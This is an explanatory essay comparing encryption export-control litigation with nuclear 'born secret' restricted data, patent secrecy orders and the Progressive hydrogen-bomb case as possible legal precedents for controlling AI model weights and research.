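# Nuclear and Biological Information Controls as Precedents for AI, Compared with Encryption

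## What did the encryption fight settle, and why look for another precedent?

Information controls are rules and agreements that limit who may learn, publish or export technical knowledge. Governments have applied them to nuclear weapons, dangerous biology and cryptography, and American policymakers now debate whether to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). Opponents of controls usually cite encryption as the precedent. In the 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a munition for export purposes, lost several court rulings over it, and gave up most of the restrictions in 2000. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that civil-society groups and academics led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla cited those rulings when they warned the government against export controls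 on AI models. Supporters of controls answer that nuclear secrecy and the oversight of dangerous biological research are closer precedents.

### Four ways to control information

Classification makes information secret by law, and people who disclose it can be punished. Information about nuclear weapons falls under an unusually strict legal category called restricted data, which some officials once hoped to copy for cryptography.

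Export licensing is looser. People may hold and discuss the information within the country, but they need a government licence to send it abroad or share it with foreign nationals. Under the American rules of the 1990s, even showing controlled software to a foreigner in California counted as an export.

A government can also attach conditions to research money, such as requiring a laboratory to submit risky experiments for review before starting them. Much American oversight of biology works this way, so a privately funded laboratory may fall outside it.

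Voluntary restraint has no legal force. Around 1940, physicists reportedly led by Leo Szilard held back papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes one withheld result, a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

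### What there is to control in an AI system

To make a modern AI model, a developer writes training code and runs it over large amounts of data on many chips. This produces a file of many gigabytes containing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to what a user types. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, but Rozenshtein points out that even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing from looking at the numbers without running the model or doing heavy computational analysis.

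An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download and run the weights. Most people who use a commercial chatbot use a model running on the company's servers, where the company can refuse requests or close an account. A developer that has released the weights can't do either to people running their own copies, and can't recall those copies.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that let a developer train a better model with the same resources. An insight may be an equation, a page of code, or a trick an engineering team learned from failed training runs. Some can be explained in a single conversation, and employees take them along when they change companies. Discussions of control mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

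### The export rules and the people who sued

Encryption software scrambles a readable message into ciphertext, which only someone with the right key can unscramble. Like other software, it exists in two forms. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler then translates the source code into object code, the zeros and ones that the machine executes. Much of the later confusion about the court cases comes from failing to distinguish source code from object code.

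Until late 1996, nonmilitary encryption was on the United States Munitions List, and the State Department licensed its export. A department official said in a court declaration that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide their communications, and mentioned terrorists and drug smugglers as well as armies.

In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish a program called Snuffle. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which condense any input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Snuffle turned such a function into an encryption system. Bernstein wrote it partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until somebody supplied a hash function. The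 State Department nevertheless told him that Snuffle was a munition, and that he needed a licence for the code, a set of instructions in English and even his academic paper. It dropped the claim about the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued.

The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held in April 1996 that source code was speech, and in December that the State Department's licensing rules were unconstitutional, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. By then the government had changed the rules. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), an order of 15 November, set the terms on which encryption would move from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export list.

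This was in part a relaxation, and people often count it as the first. In a memorandum on the change, published in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Clinton (1996) cited the spread of encryption in civilian life and the importance of the market to American business. But the order also made some of the usual objections to export controls harder to raise. Exporters of other goods could argue that foreign buyers could already get a comparable product elsewhere. Clinton declared that encryption exports could do harm even when that was true, and left it to the Commerce Secretary whether to consider foreign availability. He also declared that encryption software needed controlling for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value, an argument that became the government's main defence in court.

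The resulting rules exempted printed source code but required a licence for the same text on a floppy disk. Phil Karn, an engineer, brought a separate suit over that distinction. His web page about it, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, is subtitled "Only Americans Can Type!"

### Prior restraint

Bernstein argued that the licence requirement amounted to a prior restraint, which is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts regard prior restraints as the most serious kind of interference with First Amendment freedoms of speech and the press, and start from a heavy presumption against them.

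The modern doctrine on prior restraint dates from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and anyone who defied the order faced a $1,000 fine or a year in jail. A county attorney used the law against *The Saturday Press* of Minneapolis over nine issues printed in the autumn of 1927. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down but left room for exceptional cases. The justices thought a government at war could surely stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop transports or the number and location of soldiers.

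Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to use that exception. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam, and the government asked the courts to stop them from printing it. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held in a short unsigned opinion that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. The justices also wrote six concurring opinions and three dissents, so no single test had a majority.

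Lawyers usually quote the test from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence in *New York Times Co.*, which one other justice joined. Stewart believed the government was right about some of the documents, but he voted against it because he could not say that disclosure of any of them would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Justice William Brennan wanted stronger proof, that publication must inevitably and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a transport ship already at sea. He could find no earlier attempt by the United States to get an injunction to stop a newspaper from publishing information the newspaper held.

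Those tests apply when a government wants to suppress a particular item. Licensing systems, which require everyone to ask permission first, must also meet the requirements of *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The licensing body must decide within a short fixed time, a court must be able to review a refusal quickly, and the licensing body must go to court and carry the burden of proof. Judges have disagreed about whether the last requirement applies to every licensing scheme.

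### What the courts held

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein on 6 May. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the code does and had no interest in what it expresses. Fletcher rejected the idea that any "direct functionality," however slight, could cancel the protection that expression would otherwise have.

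That made the licensing scheme easy to fault. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, with no more specific standard. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit no longer applied if they referred the application to the President. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The holding was narrower than its reputation suggests. Fletcher wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive, and condemned only a licensing scheme that applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. The majority expressed "no opinion" on object code, since Snuffle involved none. Later writers often miss this. Mark and Scher, for example, report that the court found object code unprotected. The relief was broader than the reasoning because the judges thought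 they could not rewrite the regulations line by line to save the valid parts. They therefore upheld Patel's declaration against the encryption rules as a whole, including those on object code.

A footnote may be the most important passage for applying the case to AI. In it, the Ninth Circuit set out the Stewart and Brennan tests and observed that the government had not argued that Snuffle met them. The judges therefore never weighed a claim of imminent catastrophe against a scientist's right to publish.

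The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, compared source code to a tool for building an encryption machine. He wrote that most people who receive such code want to use it and have no interest in discussing it. He accepted that Bernstein himself might have a good claim, but thought he was wrong to bring it as a challenge to the rules as a whole. Judge Myron Bright, who joined Fletcher to form the majority, saw some merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court take the case.

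It never did, and the ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and their order, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), withdrew the May opinion. Other judges and many advocates have cited that opinion since, but it binds no court.

The ruling that did survive came from Ohio. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook, but that an electronic version would need a licence if it contained controlled code. In the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three judges held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. They wrote that courts should still consider what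 the code does when weighing the government's reasons, and that national security could outweigh the interest in speech. They described an intermediate test, much less strict than Stewart's, which requires the government to show that the harms are real and not conjectural, and that the regulation will reduce them directly and materially. They did not find the export rules unconstitutional, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider under new regulations.

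### The retreat of 2000

Those regulations had taken effect on 14 January 2000. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could export encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere, usually after a one-time technical review. Programmers could post publicly available source code online without review if they sent the bureau a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. Sales to foreign governments still generally needed a licence, except for widely available retail products, and seven countries that Washington listed as supporters of terrorism remained off limits.

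It is hard to say how much Bernstein's lawsuit contributed to this. The White House announced the new policy four months after the Ninth Circuit panel ruled, so the lawsuit may well have helped. The official explanation was commercial. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), Commerce Secretary William Daley spoke of adjusting to "marketplace realities", and the Bureau of Export Administration promised further changes if the European Union freed its own encryption trade. The new rules also freed finished commercial products, which the Ninth Circuit's free-speech reasoning did not cover. This suggests that trade was the larger cause.

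After the government loosened the rules, the lawsuits ended one by one. Karn let a court dismiss his as moot. Junger settled because he didn't want to risk his appeal victory, as he explained in a comment on LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*. Bernstein continued his case against the revised rules. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised that researchers need not email officials every time they changed an algorithm, and Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional. According to Bernstein's press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), she told him he could return if the government ever made a concrete threat against him. Brockmeier (2003) complained in *Bernstein wins, sort of* that the regulations remained in place.

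### The case for the encryption precedent, and against it

People who expect AI controls to go the same way can point to more than the court rulings. Code is easy to copy, and a licence requirement mainly stops people who apply for licences. Bernstein spent years asking permission to publish four pages that any competent programmer could have retyped from a book. The rules also burdened the people a government should want at work. Cryptographers censored themselves, and companies kept quiet about the rules because they feared the officials who granted their licences. Model weights are also a file, and they can't be recalled after one leak or one foreign release. Officials said lives were at stake with encryption too, citing terrorism, and then allowed the exports anyway.

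Supporters of controls can accept nearly all of that history and still reject the comparison. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it. The Ninth Circuit discussed credit card numbers and intercepted email, and suggested that restricting encryption might threaten everyone's privacy. The government feared losing intelligence, since encryption might conceal a plot, but the plotters would still have to find a weapon. Instructions for a nuclear bomb or a pandemic virus would supply part of the weapon, and so might an AI model able to coach a novice through the work. When the government made that kind of claim in 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. On this view, even an imperfect restriction may be worth having, because a few years' delay, or a few would-be killers never finding what they need, could outweigh a great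 deal of inconvenience to researchers.

Opponents reply that a bomb design has few innocent uses, whereas an AI model that might help a poisoner also helps students, doctors and programmers, much as encryption did. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how much the model would add to what a murderous person could already find or do, and on whether a restriction would keep the model from that person long enough to matter.

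## How does American law make nuclear information secret from birth?

Nuclear secrecy in the United States began among physicists, more than three years before the Manhattan Project and seven years before Congress passed a law. Enrico Fermi later remarked, perhaps half in jest, that "secrecy was not started by generals". In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin. By the following March, experiments indicated that each split released two or three neutrons, which might split other nuclei, and physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces the first attempt at secrecy to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then at Columbia University, who in February 1939 began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish their fission results.

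The plan let scientists keep the credit for their discoveries. Authors would submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, and editors would delay publication. Most American and British physicists in the field supported the plan and the main journals agreed to it, but it failed in 1939. Szilard's group had trouble communicating with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, and some Americans saw no need for secrecy. Officials left the matter to the scientists. At a meeting of the government's uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. By June, the physicist Gregory Breit had a committee reading fission papers before publication and circulating the sensitive ones to a few researchers.

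Szilard and others had already begun withholding papers that February, and the graphite measurement was probably the most important result they kept back. It showed that graphite absorbs few of the neutrons it slows down, and American engineers later built their reactors around graphite. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. That is plausible, but secrecy helped only because the Germans had measured carbon incorrectly.

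The scheme also failed to keep some information secret. The Princeton physicist Louis Turner withheld a paper on making plutonium in a reactor, but soon afterwards *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley report on a neighbouring element, neptunium, that hinted at the same method. British scientists had their embassy protest. The absence of papers could also reveal that research was secret. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that Fermi, Szilard and others had stopped publishing. He concluded that American nuclear research had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

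### From voluntary restraint to statute

In 1942 the army took over the bomb work, which became the Manhattan Project, and enforced a rule that people should know only what their own tasks required. Civilian science administrators had adopted this compartmentalisation earlier, apparently to convince the military that academics could keep secrets. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalisation had kept Americans from realising in the autumn of 1940 that they could produce enough light uranium for atomic bombs. British scientists, who could discuss their work with one another, reached that conclusion and told Washington in mid-1941.

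The same month, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill on the postwar control of atomic energy. It would have let basic scientific information circulate freely and restricted only the related technical information. One witness warned the senators that science and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet espionage against atomic projects in the United States and Canada. McMahon's committee dropped the distinction between science and technique, and renamed the bill's section on information from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

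The senators did not expect the secrets to last. They wrote in their report that these were matters of science and engineering that other nations could and would discover, and warned that the protection secrecy offered "grows weaker day by day".

### What counts as restricted data

Congress replaced the Act in 1954 but kept its central idea. The new Act defines restricted data as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons; on producing special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and on using that material to produce energy. The 1946 definition had not mentioned weapon design by name. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies it or moves it to another category. Congress gave that power to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency it abolished in the 1970s. The Department of Energy now has that power.

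The words "all data" are broad enough to cover information about power reactors and new ways of enriching uranium, not just warheads.

Most other American secrets are classified under an executive order, which requires an authorised official to decide that a piece of information meets the order's standard and classify it. Restricted data needs no such decision. If information falls within one of the three subjects, the restrictions apply from the moment somebody works it out, even if that person is a private citizen with no connection to the nuclear programme. Officials call such information "born classified" or "born secret". Congress never used either phrase, and the Act does not state outright that restricted data is classified. Lawyers infer that from its provisions on declassification.

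Quist explains that nuclear information is secret from birth because a new discovery about atomic energy might matter so much to national security that the government would need to control it at once, before anyone had time to review it. In practice, somebody at the Department of Energy still has to recognise that a document falls within the definition. The department has also made an exception for isotope separation, the process that yields bomb-grade uranium. Researchers may work openly on methods other than gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge until a method shows "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities. The information becomes classified at that stage, which Quist calls "adolescence".

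### How information gets out again

Because nuclear information is secret from birth, officials first have to make a judgment when they consider declassifying it, so most of the argument is about declassification. In 1946 Congress allowed the Commission to publish restricted data only "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". This test was hard to meet, because an official can nearly always imagine some adverse effect. In 1954 Congress changed the wording to "without undue risk", which lets officials accept a small danger in return for a large benefit.

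Quist writes that Congress meant the change to release more information. American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower had just offered peaceful nuclear technology to the world in his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953. The undue-risk test is still in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, along with a duty to keep reviewing what the government could release.

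Some critics wanted to reverse the presumption of secrecy. Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a committee of New York lawyers, told Congress in 1953 that atomic data should be "born free" unless it fell within narrow categories or the Commission had positive reasons for keeping it secret. In 1956 an advisory panel proposed limiting born secrecy to weapons. The Commission objected that this would take decisions about reactor technology away from a civilian agency and let the military keep such work secret. Congress did not change the definition.

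The Commission did, however, release a great deal between 1955 and 1978. Quist reports that some of the material gave other countries more help towards nuclear weapons than officials had expected, and India's nuclear explosion of 1974 added to the concern. Officials believed they had no power to reclassify declassified data. In 1981 Congress therefore let the Department of Energy limit the spread of some information without classifying it, including certain weapon designs that had already been declassified.

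Three lesser categories now exist alongside restricted data. Formerly restricted data is still secret, despite its name, and mostly concerns the military use of weapons. Transclassified foreign nuclear information concerns other countries' programmes. Unclassified controlled nuclear information includes security arrangements at nuclear plants.

The government had moved some sensitive design details, including how weapons arm and fuse, into the formerly restricted data category so that the military could use them more easily. In August 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress for the power to move such details back to the restricted category, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*. Congress has since agreed, and the current U.S. Code allows the energy and defence departments to jointly return weapon design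 information from formerly restricted data to restricted data. The provision does not cover information that the government has fully declassified.

### Crimes and injunctions

The main offence of disclosing restricted data depends on the person's state of mind, so disclosure alone is not a crime. The heaviest penalties apply to someone who discloses the data intending to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. In 1954 Congress allowed death or life imprisonment for this if the jury recommended it. It is also a crime to disclose the data with "reason to believe" that somebody will use it for either purpose, even if the person disclosing it intends neither.

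People who work in the nuclear programme face a stricter rule. A court can fine them, whatever their motives, for knowingly passing restricted data to someone they know is not authorised to receive it. In 1954 the fine was $2,500.

The Attorney General can also ask a court to forbid anything the agency believes would violate the Act, before anyone has broken the law. This provision worries publishers most, because such an injunction is a prior restraint. Congress left no clear record of whether it meant the ban on "communicating" restricted data to cover printing it in a magazine, and no court had to decide until the government sued *The Progressive* in 1979.

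The House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the Department of Energy could not make private citizens submit their work for clearance. The department had told the committee that the Act does not prohibit mere possession of restricted data. Quist, however, suggests that a person without a security clearance might create restricted data and then have no right to keep it. The department usually learns of private work only if the author volunteers it or somebody else reports it.

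The government has seldom used these powers in court. Before 1979 the only reported cases under the main disclosure provision involved espionage, and Quist counts *The Progressive* as the only private party that the government has sued for refusing to comply. At a House hearing in March 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey asked Eric Fygi, a lawyer for the Department of Energy, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi replied that this "may very well be true in this case as in other cases."

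When someone passes nuclear secrets to a foreign power, prosecutors can also use the Espionage Act, which Congress left in force. They have some reason to prefer it, because they need not show that the information meets the Atomic Energy Act's definition of restricted data. One of the main Espionage Act offences also requires only reason to believe that the information could harm the United States or help another country, while the Atomic Energy Act requires reason to believe that it will be used that way. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a weapons scientist at Los Alamos, under both laws in 1999, and accepted a guilty plea to one Espionage Act count the next year. But they still use the Atomic Energy Act. In 2022 Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer who had tried to sell submarine reactor secrets to a foreign government, pleaded guilty to conspiring to communicate restricted data.

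### When private people create restricted data

The law is hardest to apply to people who have never worked with government secrets. In 1947 the Attorney General advised the Commission that Congress had probably meant the law to cover them. He admitted that the text left room for doubt and suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin", but Congress never added them.

For years the Commission relied on polite requests. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed.

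A bigger problem arose in 1960, when several American companies began looking into gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the uranium isotope useful in bombs from the more common one. The Commission feared that cheap, easily hidden centrifuge plants would help other countries make weapons. From April 1961 it required a permit for access to classified centrifuge information, even for companies that didn't want any of the Commission's own secrets. It then spent most of the decade trying to write a fuller rule on privately created restricted data.

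Lawyers could not agree that the Commission had authority over private data. In 1965 an official told the Commission that the Justice Department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act applied to such data. The department later accepted a draft that did not mention criminal penalties. But when the Commission published its proposal in 1967, a committee of New York lawyers raised the same doubt. They pointed out that Congress had not clearly considered private research in 1946 or 1954, because hardly any important private research existed then. After yet another draft in January 1969, the commissioners sent the legal questions out for further study, and they never issued the rule.

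They had meanwhile asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research, and all four did. Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan company, consulted the Commission about using lasers to produce fusion, work that might also help in designing hydrogen bombs. As it had in the 1950s, the Commission signed a contract that paid the company nothing but gave the government a legal basis for controlling the results.

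A secrecy contract does little to restrain someone who never signed one and works from public sources. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used unclassified sources to design a plutonium bomb on paper for a physics project supervised by Freeman Dyson. Phillips said he wanted to show how easily terrorists could do the same. Under the government's reading of the Act, a new bomb design is restricted data even if its author has never held a clearance and drew only on public information. But the government did not prosecute Phillips, and it would have had trouble proving that a student trying to warn the public meant to injure the United States.

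In 1998 the Department of Energy adopted rules that made born secrecy harder to apply to privately created information. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may determine that such information is restricted data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first determination came on 26 June 2001 and covered information about SILEX, a process that enriches uranium with lasers. The Act had not changed, so in theory the SILEX information had been secret since its inventors first thought of it. In practice the department now formally decides whether private work is secret, much as other agencies do with ordinary secrets.

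### Patent secrecy orders

The government can also impose secrecy on a private inventor through the patent system. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the head of a defence agency can tell the Patent Office that disclosing an invention would be "detrimental to the national security". The Patent Office cannot overrule the agency, and must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret.

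Unlike born secrecy, this system requires an official to make a decision about each invention, and the process starts only when somebody applies for a patent. A researcher who publishes in a journal instead can avoid it. Nuclear inventors have less freedom, because the Atomic Energy Act requires anyone who invents something useful for producing or using special nuclear material either to apply for a patent or to report the invention to the Department of Energy.

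Patent secrecy has covered far more inventions than the well-known nuclear cases suggest. The Patent Office had 6,149 secrecy orders in force at the end of 1958, about 3,500 in 1980, and roughly 6,000 in the early 2020s. Many cover inventions that the government owns or paid for. Of the 1,117 orders that the Department of Energy renewed in 1979, only 76 concerned privately owned patent applications. The orders on private inventions lasted 11 years on average.

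The House Committee on Government Operations harshly criticized the system of secrecy orders. As of 1980, no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified, and nobody had tested the law against the First Amendment. Inventors had a right to compensation, but they had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that its patent board had requested. Orders could also remain in force after the reason for them had gone. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, partly because destroying the classified scrap would have cost around $650,000, but the secrecy order on the tile's patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

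### The proposal to treat cryptography like the atom

In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a cipher device. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had requested the order. After it attracted publicity, an internal NSA review found it unwarranted because the material had already appeared in print. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error. Inman had personally approved another secrecy order, on a voice scrambler by four private inventors, after the agency's reviewers disagreed about it.

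That October Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director and indicated that the agency would like authority similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's. He made the case in a speech in January 1979. The export rules did not stop anyone from publishing cryptographic research inside the United States, and patent secrecy applied only to people who sought patents. He argued that publication could do harm because foreign governments might learn to strengthen codes that the NSA could read, and outsiders might rediscover and expose the principles behind American code machines.

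Inman had much milder restrictions in mind than born secrecy. They would cover only a central core of information likely to do discernible harm. The government would bear the burden of proof, need approval from a court, perhaps a special one that could handle secrets, and compensate people who lost money. Several of these terms resemble the safeguards the Supreme Court had required of film censors in *Freedman*. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, restricts information before any official has proved anything.

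Davida and David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, debated Inman before the House committee in March 1980. Davida argued that computer science had no clear line between theory and application, because anyone with a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into a working cipher machine almost overnight. McMahon's attempt to separate atomic science from atomic technique had failed because of the same difficulty. Inman conceded that it would be "extraordinarily difficult to try to police ideas" and said that no system would work unless the researchers agreed to it.

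By then the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had set up a Public Cryptography Study Group to look for such an agreement. Davida and the NSA's general counsel were members. In May 1980 the group's co-chairman, the law professor Ira Michael Heyman, told members that the agency wanted something analogous to the Atomic Energy Act, preferably voluntary. The members could not see the secrets that would show whether published research had ever done damage, so the general counsel asked them to accept without proof, at least provisionally, that the danger was real. They voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint but reserved judgment on whether to recommend one.

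A subcommittee outlined the procedure that autumn. Authors and publishers would voluntarily send the NSA any article containing a narrowly defined kind of cryptographic information. If the agency objected and the two sides could not agree, the article would go to five advisers with security clearances, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. They would recommend whether the government should try to stop publication. The subcommittee called this "largely, but not completely, voluntary". In 1981 the study group recommended voluntary review, with Davida dissenting. An author who disagreed with the NSA could still publish unless the government persuaded a court to intervene.

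Researchers had reason to wonder whether any arrangement would stay voluntary. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, told the computer scientist Leonard Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The NSA wanted to fund them instead. Adleman said he would not accept the agency's money because he worried that the NSA might classify his work and cut off his support if he objected.

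The House Committee on Government Operations published its report that December, treating patents, cryptography and restricted data as three areas in which the government could classify private ideas. It found "no shred of evidence" that private work on cryptography was born secret, but warned that it might become so through regulation or agreement while Congress paid no attention. It asked the Justice Department to examine whether the voluntary review scheme was compatible with the First Amendment. It set out the history of restricted data but postponed its conclusions on the subject because it was still waiting for documents from the *Progressive* case.

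### Why Congress did not extend born secrecy

Congress never gave the NSA the authority that Inman wanted. It gave no single explanation, but the most convincing of several reasons in the debate concerns where the information came from. In 1946 nearly all American atomic research was done in government facilities, and the government owned almost all the fissionable material. Quist argues that this made it natural to treat new atomic data as secret from the start, whereas most other defence technology began with private companies, so the government had to act to make it secret. Cryptography had also once belonged largely to governments, but by 1980 universities were publishing on it and companies were selling it.

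AI research also takes place mostly outside the government, which complicates Mark and Scher's use of the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying it.

Ordinary users of cryptography also stood to lose from secrecy. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, argued that the United States had the most to fear from weak encryption because it was the most computerised country in the world. He wrote that most countries outside the third world already had secure code machines, so the NSA would gain little by holding back public research.

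There were also serious constitutional and practical objections. The House committee thought that the intelligence agencies' efforts to restrict public cryptography raised "enormous questions of constitutional validity". Earlier in 1980, the Commerce Department had advised Congress against even monitoring published technical information for sensitive material. Americans had produced an estimated 1.5 million scientific and technical reports in 1978 alone. The department expected monitoring to be expensive and largely ineffective, partly because foreign readers usually have trouble reproducing a technology without talking to the people who developed it. It acknowledged that review before publication would stop more exports, but considered the First Amendment problems serious.

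Officials still had the export rules. In February 1980 the State Department clarified that cryptographers could publish within the United States without approval, but needed a licence to disclose controlled technical data to foreigners, even at an academic meeting. The controls covered algorithms with an "advanced cryptologic application". Bernstein faced the same rules in 1992, when he asked whether he could publish Snuffle.

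## What did the Progressive magazine case decide?

In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, from printing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. As far as the judge knew, no American court had issued such an order against a publication before. The order lasted six months, until a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case. Government lawyers had suggested since 1947 that a private person's own work could be restricted data, but now they had to persuade a court of it.

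### Morland's research and the restraining order

Howard Morland, who wrote the article, was a freelance writer with an economics degree and five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, and Samuel Day, its managing editor, commissioned him in 1978 to write about the secrecy around nuclear weapons production. They hoped that people who understood the weapons would argue about them more, and that this would help disarmament.

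Morland had no security clearance and had never had access to classified weapons documents. Over six months he read public material, toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission and interviewed government employees, usually telling them who he was and what he wanted. Some of them may have let classified information slip, so it is only roughly true that he worked from open sources.

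The difficulty of his task is also debatable. George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design, and none had succeeded. Then a student showed him the draft article, whose author had hardly any scientific training. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print it, and when the editors refused, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy.

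The editors also sent the department a copy themselves on 27 February 1979 and asked it to check the technical details. According to the findings in Warren's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), officials replied that a significant portion was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the magazine could publish the rest. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer answered that the magazine would publish the article unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued the next day.

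The only federal judge in Madison, where the magazine had its offices, was a friend of the magazine and stepped aside. Robert Warren, a judge from Milwaukee, took the case and issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March. He said he would think "long and hard" before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda.

The magazine had few allies in the press. *The Washington Post*, which had fought the government over the Pentagon Papers, told the magazine to forget about publishing. In the Pentagon Papers case, the *New York Times*'s lawyer, Alexander Bickel, had said he would draw the line at the hydrogen bomb. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, attacked the government's legal theory at length but concluded that it might be wiser not to push the case to a final decision. James Goodale, an executive at the *Times*, worried about asking conservative courts to rule on such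 unsympathetic facts.

### Evidence in secret

Warren decided the case on written statements and oral argument, without a hearing at which lawyers could cross-examine the experts. The most important statements were classified, and the magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read them. Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could publish, so their lawyers could not tell them what was in the classified statements.

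The government's leading witness was the physicist Hans Bethe. The Atomic Energy Commission had censored his own article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Bethe stated that the concepts in Morland's manuscript did not appear in the public literature, and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. For the defence, Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory stated that any competent physicist could work out the same information from an encyclopedia article. Bethe's 1950 article was among Postol's sources. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory who knew the classified designs, also disputed the government's claims as a witness for the magazine.

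Judge Warren had no scientific training and could hardly settle this disagreement by reading statements. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, suggested that he appoint a panel of experts to advise him. He declined because he thought a panel would only add more opinions.

### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The magazine's main defence was that its information was already public and that any diligent person could find it. The government conceded that some of the information was public, but argued that facts from public sources could become dangerous enough to censor once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them.

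Warren largely accepted this. He reasoned that a writer needs skill to pick out the relevant facts, ask the right questions and make good guesses, so readers can learn more from a finished article than from the scattered sources. He cited the British scientist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, though other people could look at the same photograph and learn nothing of the kind.

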